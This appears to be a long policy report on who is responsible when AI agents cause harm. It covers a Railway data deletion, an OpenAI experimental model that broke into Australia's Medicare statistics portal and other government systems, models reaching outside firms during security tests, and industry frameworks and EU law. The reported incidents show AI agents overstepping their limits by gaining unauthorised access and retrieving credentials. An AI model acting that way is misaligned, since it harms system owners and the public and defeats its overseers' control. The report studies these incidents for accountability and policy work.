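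Railway's changes were technical, and Abdelwahab's post did not mention payment for the lost weekend. PocketOS and the rental firms had done the emergency work themselves. Crane said he had contacted lawyers.

### How long is long enough?

Abdelwahab wrote that after the change "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is true of an instant deletion through the API, but a delayed delete helps only if somebody notices before the delay ends. The condition is simple:

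time to notice + time to act < recovery window

Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday, after everyone has gone home, and an engineer discovers the loss 63 hours later, at 09:00 on Monday. A 48-hour recovery window would have closed at 18:00 on Sunday, 15 hours before the engineer arrived. If Monday were a public holiday, the engineer would discover the loss 87 hours after the deletion.

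Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, which would have been well within the window. He presumably noticed so quickly because it broke a service that people were using. An archive of old invoices might go unopened until the end of the quarter. The right length for the window depends on how often people use the data and whether anyone works at weekends, and the customer knows more about both than the hosting company does.

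Railway could keep deleted data for a week instead of 48 hours, or let each customer choose. Longer storage costs more, and some customers need data destroyed promptly, such as personal records that someone has asked them to erase. An immediate alert may be cheaper. If it reaches an engineer at 18:05 on Friday, 48 hours is plenty of time to restore the data. The platform can send the alert, but the customer has to make sure someone reads it.

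As with Amazon's block on public buckets, the agent's credentials should also not let it end the waiting period, because it could then destroy the data at once.

### Telling the people affected: the Medicare portal

Crane could see that his data was gone, but the Australian government did not know for nearly three months that an AI agent had entered one of its systems. It found out from the company that ran the agent.

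In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had difficulty finding them, it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

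Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and text messages that the government released in November. The dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
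| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Other reports date the access to 18 June, because it was still 18 June in Universal Time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from access to notification, but it uses Universal Time for the start date and Australian time for the end date. The gap is 83 days in either time zone. TechRadar also dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, a day before the latest date the documents allow.

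#### Why detection took 54 days

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI began to search its records of earlier training and testing for similar behaviour. It found the incident only because of that search. The Australian agency had not detected it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the intrusion was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

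OpenAI said the search was costing it more than US$500,000 a day, with its models reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world. Few application makers could pay for a search like that, and none could have carried out this one, because only OpenAI had the records. In this case OpenAI was clearly the company that should search, because it had trained the model, run it and chosen the task.

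The portal's operator still bears some responsibility. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its own systems had missed the breach. The portal was an old system, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the minister responsible had asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

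#### Why notification took another 29 days

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. That is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and a vague one is hard to act on. But the notice was still inaccurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its 28 September statement, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

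That correction matters for recovery because an operator whose system credentials have been copied needs to replace them as well as fix the original vulnerability. Even an early, incomplete notice would have let Services Australia take the portal offline or change its passwords while OpenAI continued its review.

OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported Kwon's explanation that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. OpenAI may have had a better channel. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam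 Altman, about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had by then known about the incident for several weeks.

The government caused some of the delay itself, taking nine days to pass the news from an agency's inbox to the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies. That is short compared with OpenAI's 83 days, but an attacker who had found the same hole could have done a lot of damage in that time.

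Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal mostly held aggregate statistics. He also said that the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared normal. But OpenAI later said that its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query one of them, a reporting system of the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI could not say how much of the information they queried should have been accessible.

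#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gives models stored copies of web pages instead. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and will notify affected organisations before it fully understands what happened. After another intrusion, in New South Wales, it alerted the state government within 48 hours.

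He also said that the company is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI set all these standards for itself, although it told the inquiry that it would support mandatory disclosure. The Australian government has since accepted a recommendation for a fixed reporting deadline but has not yet said how long companies will have.

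## Why is a lasting division of responsibility hard to write down?

AI vendors often treat security flaws as somebody else's responsibility. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) reports that when researchers told vendors about flaws, the vendors "almost universally" replied that they were responsible only for the model's security, and that prompt injection, browser security and user error were out of scope. Each vendor could defend this answer, since a prompt injection usually involves a web page, a harness and a user as well as a model, but nobody had agreed to fix the flaws.

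A shared responsibility framework is meant to prevent this. It is a published table that assigns safety and security duties to the parties supplying and using a system. Cloud companies have long used a simple version, in which the provider secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there. Two industry groups published more detailed versions for AI in May and June 2026.

### Five layers and one accountable party

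The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its framework on 26 May. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) extends an earlier model from Microsoft, which had three layers: the AI platform, the application and its use. CoSAI's version has five:

| Layer | Example from the business trip |
|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | The employer's travel rules |
| AI Information | Which client details the agent may read |
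| AI Application | The travel application |
| AI Platform | The service that runs the agent |
| AI Model Provider | The company that trained the model |

The main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result. Other parties can be "responsible", which in charts of this kind means they do the work.

Suppose a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks, and the platform provider for keeping one customer's systems isolated from another's. It holds the application developer accountable for the guardrails and data access controls, and the organisation using the chatbot for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. The four can then each check their own controls instead of arguing about whose fault the leak was.

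These assignments depend on how the customer buys the system. A customer might rent bare computers and run everything on them, build on a managed platform, or subscribe to a finished application. CoSAI shows the effect by listing who is accountable for each kind of text that a model receives:

| Text | Rented computers | Managed platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
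| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Instructions for calling tools | Customer | Provider of the agent platform | Application developer |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

Accountability also changes as an agent becomes more independent. CoSAI uses six levels, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the agent may do | Who is accountable for its behaviour |
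|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Give information, or take single steps that a person starts | The user or organisation |
| L2–L3 | Carry out an approved plan, or work within guardrails while a person monitors it | The application developer |
| L4–L5 | Work alone in one domain, or make decisions across several | The application developer and the provider of the agent platform, jointly |

A user can change an agent's level in seconds. Someone who approves each of Claude Code's commands is roughly at L1. In auto mode, where a person deals mainly with exceptions, that user is closer to L4. On CoSAI's scale, switching to auto mode would move accountability for a wrongly deleted file from the user to Anthropic, which supplies both the application and the platform. But the Gusto engineer who uses auto mode said he was still responsible for what happened.

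### An owner for every agent

The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry group, published its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) four weeks later. It takes 247 security controls that the Alliance had already divided among five roles, from the cloud provider to the customer, and maps them onto a ten-layer design for agents.

The most important addition is the "Agent Owner", which has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does. On the business trip, the employer would naturally be the owner. It could hire other companies to secure the agent, but it would still have to answer for a wrong booking. The model also traces accountability through sub-agents, so every sub-agent has an owner too.

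CoSAI tries to assign responsibility for each part of a system to the right party, while the Alliance also names someone responsible for the whole system. The Alliance's approach would probably be more useful to an injured customer, who may not know which part failed.

Individual platforms publish narrower terms. Anthropic's *Security model* covers customers of its managed agent service who run the sandbox (the isolated environment where an agent's tools operate) on their own computers. Anthropic secures the parts it runs, such as the work queue and the separation between customers. The customer is responsible for nine areas, including network access, key storage and tools' permissions inside the sandbox.

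Anthropic also lists what it cannot do for these customers. For example, it can cut off a stolen key from the next request onwards, but it can't know that the key was stolen, so the customer has to detect the theft.

Even a simple setting can require both the platform and the customer to act. When a customer attaches a memory store (a collection of saved notes) as read-only, Anthropic refuses any changes to the original. But the sandbox holds a working copy, which the agent can alter by running a command there. The agent may then rely on the altered notes for the rest of the session. Customers who need to prevent this must switch off the agent's general command tool and avoid giving it other tools that can write to the sandbox.

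Google Cloud divides responsibility for software updates in a similar way on its agent platform. Google releases new versions of its prebuilt software when it finds vulnerabilities, and customers must make sure they use the latest one. If a fix is available but a customer never updates, the terms make clear that the customer's omission left the system exposed.

These terms are more precise than either industry framework because each covers one product and one supplier. The supplier wrote them, so it had a reason to keep its own list of responsibilities short.

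### Does CoSAI's framework fit together?

CoSAI breaks its principle of a single accountable party. At L4 and L5, two companies share accountability for the agent's behaviour. A table of the evidence each party should keep also lists two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers.

CoSAI's assignments for human override, which lets a person stop or redirect an agent, also conflict. Its guidance on agentic applications requires application developers to build the override mechanisms, but its section on agent platforms assigns them to the platform provider. Both leave the policy to the deploying organisation.

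Separating the override into its components solves most of the problem. The platform provider could be accountable for making the stop command work, the application developer for providing a button that sends it, and the deployer for deciding who may press the button. Each activity then has one accountable party, as the principle requires.

Someone still has to make sure the pieces work together. Suppose the button sends one stop command to the main agent, but the platform needs a separate command for each sub-agent. The sub-agents keep running even though both companies have built what they promised. CoSAI does require regular override tests, which could catch this. A stop could also come too late, since CoSAI's example table allows up to ten seconds for an immediate halt and the PocketOS deletion took nine.

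Shared accountability is harder to remove for an agent's behaviour than for its components, because several parties can contribute to the same mistake. An agent might book a room in the wrong Cambridge because the model misread the ambiguous name and the application didn't tell it to check the country. The employer may also have allowed payment without a final check of the address. Assigning each of these controls to one party doesn't determine who is accountable for the booking.

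In such cases it may be more accurate to say that several parties share the blame. A framework can still name one party to lead the response, such as the travel application, which would cancel the room and contact the others. It would do this before investigators divide the blame, because the hotel's free cancellation period may end that evening.

### Harness assumptions become outdated

A harness contains many assumptions about what a model can't do by itself. Anthropic gives an example from an agent it built for long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so engineers made the harness clear the text periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the workaround was no longer needed.

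That workaround concerned performance, but similar changes can affect safety duties. Many harnesses send the result of every tool call back to the model. Anthropic instead let Claude Opus 4.6 write code that filtered the results first, which raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 45.3% to 61.6%. Data can then pass from one tool to another without appearing in the model's context. If a framework told application developers to inspect everything sent back to the model, they would miss some of this data. Whoever runs the code would be better able to check it.

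Other assumptions fail because a stronger model can get past a barrier that stopped a weaker one. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like those in its own tests this summer, but that this may stop being true as models improve.

However, some rules remain useful no matter how good the model becomes. A €300 limit on a hotel payment is one example, because it sets what the traveller has allowed. Anthropic likewise thinks dedicated tools, which let a harness check a particular kind of action, can still be worthwhile for some high-stakes actions.

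Framework authors could therefore make some duties last longer by describing the required result rather than how to achieve it. For example, "The application must keep payments within the user's limit" could still apply after several generations of models, while "The harness must show an approval prompt before each payment" may not apply after the next redesign.

### One company can fill several roles

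One company can fill several roles in CoSAI's framework. CoSAI lists Google's Gemini as a finished application, Vertex AI as a managed platform and Compute Engine as rented infrastructure, and it also names Google among the model providers. The framework assigns duties to roles, so Google takes on the duties of each role it fills.

Customers can benefit from buying everything from one company. If Google's application fails because of Google's model, the customer doesn't have to work out which team was at fault. But two teams in the same company may never write down who checks what, because they don't need the kind of contract that separate companies usually do.

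The overlap is more confusing when a company supplies the whole system to one customer and only part of it to another. Anthropic controls the model, harness and application when someone uses Claude Code on a subscription, but it may supply only the model when another company builds a travel application on Claude. No general statement of what Anthropic is accountable for can be correct in both cases.

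A customer can also change roles without meaning to. CoSAI treats a company that lightly customises a model, for example by writing instructions for it, as an application developer, and one that significantly modifies a model for distribution as a model provider. A travel company that retrains a model on its booking records and offers it to partner agencies could be either. If it is a model provider, its duties include testing the model's safety and publishing its vulnerabilities.

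### Failures with several causes

In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached an outside company's systems during a security test. Irregular had supplied the test environment, which was connected to the internet when it should not have been. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular confirmed that Anthropic had earlier disclosed the same problem with the environment.

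Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) instead attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. It said that measures on both sides, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic decided to make its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

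Meta's explanation did not satisfy the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), whose letter questioned Meta's own safeguards, including how the company detected unusual behaviour and who could authorise weaker guardrails during a test.

Meta's statement could be accurate and still leave out part of the cause. Suppose Meta and Irregular could each have checked the connection before the test, and either check would have revealed the problem. If neither checked, each omission was a cause of the whole failure. Blaming Irregular for all of it doesn't show that Meta had nothing to fix. The facts alone also don't settle whether it would be fair to split the blame equally.

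Irregular acknowledged human error in setting up the test. It explained that the mistake was hard to spot because some realistic tests need controlled internet access, so an open connection is not always an error. The incidents also occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers. OpenAI, which had a similar incident in an outside test, said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping.

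#### Why shared losses weaken incentives

Joint causes also affect what companies do before anything goes wrong. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) models people working together when an outsider can observe only their combined result. In the model, each person bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the value it adds, so each does too little.

The same reasoning applies to losses. Suppose a travel application and an agent platform together face expected losses of €100,000 a year from agents' mistakes. Each company can add a check that costs €25,000 a year and reduces the expected losses by €40,000. Both checks are worth having, but whether the companies add them depends on who bears the losses:

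| Who bears the losses | What the application's maker saves by adding its check | What the platform's operator saves by adding its check | Checks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays half | €20,000 | €20,000 | Neither |
| The application's maker pays everything | €40,000 | €0 | The application's only |
| Each pays the full amount | €40,000 | €40,000 | Both |

A company that bears a share *s* of the losses adds a check when *s* × (reduction in losses) is greater than the cost of the check. Every company has the right incentive only if every *s* equals 1. But if the companies only divide the losses between them, their shares must add up to 1, so two or more companies can't each have a share of 1. Holmström proved a similar result for teams that divide everything they produce among their members.

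His solution requires an outsider who can impose penalties larger than the loss or keep some of the gains. In the example, a regulator could fine each company the full amount. Companies are unlikely to agree to this voluntarily, and a small application maker might go bankrupt before paying.

In this model, holding a single party accountable, as CoSAI wants, gives that company a strong incentive but can leave the others with none.

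Holmström assumed that nobody could observe each person's effort, so better evidence weakens the problem. CoSAI asks each party to keep such evidence, including test results and records of agents' actions. If logs show whether a company performed its check, a contract can require the check and penalise the company for skipping it. But the contract has to list the right checks in advance.

### Contracts cannot list every case

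Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what each party must do in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, writing rules for the foreseeable ones costs money, and a court may be unable to verify what happened.

Contracts for testing AI systems can leave such a gap. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on this summer's incidents, points out that these contracts usually cover one engagement, setting out which systems the tester may attack, when it must stop and what happens to the data. But a fault in the tester's infrastructure can affect many customers at once, and a customer may have no right to learn about a fault that the tester finds while working for somebody else.

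The commentary proposes three additions: the tester would keep a dated record of the environment and network settings for every run, notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, and check a customer's old runs on request. All three seem sensible, but they address a past failure, and the next one may expose a different gap.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that the owner of an asset has the right to make any decision about it that a contract doesn't give to someone else. They called these rights the residual rights of control.

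Ownership affects what people are willing to invest. Suppose a travel company spends €200,000 on safety checks that work with only one agent platform. The platform's owner could later change how tool calls work or raise its price, and the travel company would lose much of the benefit. If the company expects this, it may spend less on the checks.

Hart and John Moore extended the argument to larger groups in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). In their model, assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner. This gives one reason for a company to own both a model and a harness designed only for that model. But these theories concern investment and bargaining between the contracting parties, so they don't show which arrangement is best for a stranger whose data an agent exposes.

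Control over unforeseen problems tends to stay with whoever owns the system, even if a framework makes someone else accountable. An employer may be the Agent Owner, but if a fault in a rented platform makes its agent misbehave, only the platform's owner can repair the fault. Existing terms partly reflect this. Microsoft says that security duties generally belong to whoever performs the task. This rule covers even tasks that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when nobody performed a task because each party expected the other to do it.

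### Are the layers more stable than the companies?

CoSAI's reply to many of these difficulties is that organisations and their roles vary, but the dependencies between the layers "remain invariant". An application needs a platform, and the platform needs a model, whichever companies supply them. If this is right, a lasting framework should describe the layers and let each customer fill in which companies currently supply them.

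The history of Anthropic's harness supports this view. As developers moved from writing their own loops to using Anthropic's managed service, the supplier of the harness changed, but somebody always had to do its job.

Yet work can also move from one layer to another. Filtering tool results was the harness's job until Anthropic gave it to the model, and auto mode moved many approvals from people to a classifier. Both changes left the same layers in place, but a duty assigned to one of them no longer matched the work done there.

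SiliconANGLE's analysts raise a broader objection, arguing that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, while agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. An AI travel agent might use another company's agent to compare prices, and each agent has its own application, platform and model. A diagram of the layers doesn't show how much authority the first agent gave the second.

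Experts also don't agree on what the layers are. Microsoft's model has three, CoSAI's has five and the Alliance's has ten. The different counts aren't a serious problem, since people can divide the same system more or less finely. But CoSAI says that future major versions of its framework may restructure the layers, so it doesn't seem to regard the present five as permanent. The layers are more useful as a checklist of jobs that somebody must do than as a permanent guide to who should do them.

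### Versions, reviews and default owners

CoSAI plans to update its framework in numbered versions. Minor versions will add components, while major ones may change the structure. A platform and its customer can cite version 1.0 in their contract so that both know which table they accepted. But they would have to renegotiate the contract to adopt version 2.0, and a small customer may have little influence over a large platform's terms.

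CoSAI also recommends reviewing the autonomy level of more independent agents every quarter. That is probably often enough for a stable product but can be too slow when a supplier changes an important setting. For example, auto mode became the default on some Claude Code plans in mid-August with a week's notice. A company that finished its quarterly review on 1 August might not have looked at the setting again until November.

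It would be safer to also review duties whenever the model, a default setting or the host changes, a tool is added, or an incident occurs. CoSAI already requires organisations to test the emergency stop monthly or after each deployment for the agents it classes as most independent. Reviews like these depend on someone noticing the event, so suppliers would need to tell customers about changes that affect their duties.

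Versions and reviews don't help when something goes wrong and nobody has been assigned the duty to deal with it. The Alliance's Agent Owner role fills that gap by ensuring that some party always has to respond, even if nobody foresaw the failure when writing the framework.

However, the owner may have little control over the cause. A small travel company could be accountable for a fault in an agent platform it can't inspect. Making the company bear every loss would also leave the platform's operator with nothing to gain by adding its check, as in the second row of the incentives table.

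A default owner therefore needs rights as well as duties. It should be able to stop the agent, get the relevant logs and be told promptly about faults in the systems the agent uses. Its contracts should also let it recover money from a supplier whose failure caused a loss. With those rights, the deployer is a reasonable default owner, because it chose to use the agent and knows what the agent is for.

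A platform may refuse to grant them under its current terms. The deployer and the platform can also agree to a division of responsibility that ignores everyone else. If an agent sends a guest's passport details to the wrong hotel, for example, the guest hasn't signed either company's contract. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to law, contracts and each organisation's policies, so the law matters most for that guest.

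## Where do laws and regulators place responsibility?

Some laws require a company to act before anything goes wrong, for example by building a stop button, and let a regulator fine it if it doesn't. Others determine who must compensate the victim after harm has occurred. Governments also publish voluntary guidance, which a court might later use to judge how careful a company was.

In the EU, the AI Act mostly sets duties that apply before harm occurs, while the Product Liability Directive covers compensation afterward. Neither law has a category for agent platforms, so the duties of a company that runs agents or issues their credentials depend on which other category it fits.

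### The trip agent under the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate rules for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them, although the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Three of the Act's roles matter for the business trip:

- The provider of the general-purpose model is the company that trained it.
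- The provider of the AI system is whoever develops the travel application, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.
- The deployer is the employer, which uses the system in its work. Someone who books a private holiday is not a deployer.

An employer that builds a travel agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer.

Under the EU AI Act, the model provider must document the model and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in putting it in this category.

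The travel application's maker has fewer duties, because booking hotels is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It must still avoid prohibited practices, such as exploiting a customer's disability in a way that causes significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, it must also design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from the industry foundation AAIF, notes that the Commission's guidance on this rule includes agents among its examples. A hotel receptionist who gets a message from the agent may not know it is AI, even though the traveller does.

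The AI Act does not require the application to ask before it pays or to check which Cambridge the calendar entry refers to. It leaves these choices to the companies, though laws on payments, consumer rights and data protection may impose other duties.

### The hiring agent

Now suppose the employer uses an agent to read job applications and rank the candidates. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It exempts some minor tasks, but not systems that profile people, and ranking candidates generally involves profiling. The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

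For a high-risk system, Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to carry it out. Other duties follow a similar pattern:

| Subject | Provider of the hiring agent | Employer as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the agent so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |
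| Instructions | Write them | Follow them |
| Logs | Make the agent record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Serious risks | Correct the agent | Suspend its use and tell the provider |
| People affected | Give the deployer the information it needs | Tell staff and candidates that it uses the agent |

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. In Yan's experiment, however, people approved almost half of the overreach that an automated reviewer had flagged for them. An employer that gives one recruiter 300 rankings to check in a day might formally satisfy the provider's instructions and still get very little oversight. Article 26 helps somewhat by requiring the employer to give overseers the necessary support.

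The Act covers platforms mainly in Article 25. A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the hiring agent runs on a rented runtime, the agent's maker could therefore insist on access to the records the employer needs for oversight. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

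#### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 also covers changes of role. A company takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The third rule could give an employer duties it did not expect. Suppose a company subscribes to a general office agent for summarising documents, and its personnel department sets the agent up to rank 200 job applicants. The company may now be the provider of a high-risk hiring system, with duties to test and document software it did not write. It is unclear how much an employer must do before it has changed the system's purpose. A permanent screening process looks like a much clearer case than one employee asking about two CVs.

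The office agent's original supplier must then cooperate with the employer and give it information and technical access. But the supplier does not have this duty if it clearly said that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. A single sentence in a platform's terms can therefore leave the employer with the provider's duties and much less help in meeting them.

### Which dates apply now?

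The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The National Law Review gives the new date for hiring systems, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists the dates for labelling AI-generated content.

| Date | What starts to apply |
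|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including hiring agents |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery |

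The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring agents were due to start on 2 August 2026 but have been delayed by 16 months. Until they start, employers can use these agents without meeting the oversight duties in Article 26, although data protection and discrimination law already apply.

### Who pays for a defective agent?

The AI Act lets regulators impose fines but doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Victims can seek compensation under national contract and negligence law, or under the rules on defective products, which the EU rewrote in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

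Under the directive, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software now counts as a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text that the two bodies prepared for signature. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims, include software that customers use only through the cloud and treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information by itself is not a product, so an agent that deletes files probably fits the directive better than a chatbot that gives bad advice.

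#### Component makers

Under the directive, when a defective component makes a whole product defective, the injured person can claim from the maker of either. A component can be software or a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. A travel application's model and the runtime the application depends on could both qualify as components, in which case the directive would cover model providers and platform operators.

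The application's maker is liable for a component only if it integrated the component, or authorised or consented to its integration. According to the European Parliament and Council, merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent. This distinction is hard to apply to agents. A maker that builds a payment service into its application has clearly accepted that service, but if the agent finds a booking tool by itself while it works, the maker may only have made the connection possible.

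The maker might still be liable for the agent's choice of tool, because another recital says a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

A component maker also has a defence if the defect came from the larger product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. For example, a model provider might argue that its model was safe enough and that the travel application had failed to limit what the model could delete. A court would then need evidence about how the harness worked.

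#### Updates, attacks and careless users

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. The directive treats a manufacturer as having control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a cloud-based agent may be as long as the service exists.

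An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. If hidden text on a web page makes a defective agent delete a user's files, the manufacturer can't deduct the attacker's share of the blame from the compensation it owes the user. But the user's own fault can reduce that compensation.

Approval prompts make it harder to decide whether the user is at fault. Under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. A maker that knows people approve more than 90% of prompts would struggle to argue that a careless click was unforeseeable. A court could still decide that a user who ignored a clear and unusual warning was partly to blame.

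#### Later modifications

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it didn't change.

Product safety law sometimes defines what counts as a substantial modification. Where it doesn't, a modification counts only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. Giving a calendar assistant the power to control a customer's heating could qualify, but changing its colour scheme would not. Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify, and may not count if the manufacturer expected the replacement and assessed its risks beforehand.

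#### Which losses count?

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. Several failures that agents could cause fall outside the directive:

| Harm | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A defective agent turns off a tenant's heating and she becomes ill | Yes, as personal injury |
| A defective agent deletes a private user's family photos | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
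| An agent books a room in the wrong Cambridge | No, the loss is purely economic |
| An agent emails an itinerary to a stranger | No, a privacy breach alone is not enough |
| A hiring agent rejects a candidate because of her ethnicity | No, discrimination alone is not enough |
| An agent deletes a company's production database | No, the data are professional and the victim is a company |

The photos also have to be costly to recover. If the user has a free backup, she may have no material loss to claim for.

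Lawyers already disagree about whether the directive covers files used for both work and private life. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says it covers data unless they are used exclusively for professional purposes. However, the directive's article on damage covers only data "not used for professional purposes", and the recitals exclude data used even partly for professional purposes. A freelancer whose agent deletes a mixed folder might therefore get no compensation for the work files.

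PocketOS would have had no claim under the directive even if the rules had applied in April 2026. Its rights against the companies involved depended on its contracts and ordinary national law.

#### Getting the evidence

A victim may not know whether the fault lay in the model, the harness or a platform. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

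Germany has gone further than this by extending disclosure to companies outside the lawsuit. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), its courts will be able to order it from suppliers and software providers, among others. A claimant who sues the maker of a travel application might therefore obtain logs from the platform that ran it. The platform can resist if disclosure would reveal its trade secrets, and a court won't presume that the application was defective just because the platform refused.

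### When do the new liability rules start?

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left out products supplied on the 9th.

An agent that a company launched in October 2026 could come under the new rules later. The recitals treat a product as newly supplied at the moment an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies it. For software that changes every month, the date of the first release may therefore not determine which law applies.

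The directive also has to become national law before a victim can rely on it against a company, and many countries were late. In its August count, Reed Smith put the 27 member states into four groups:

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
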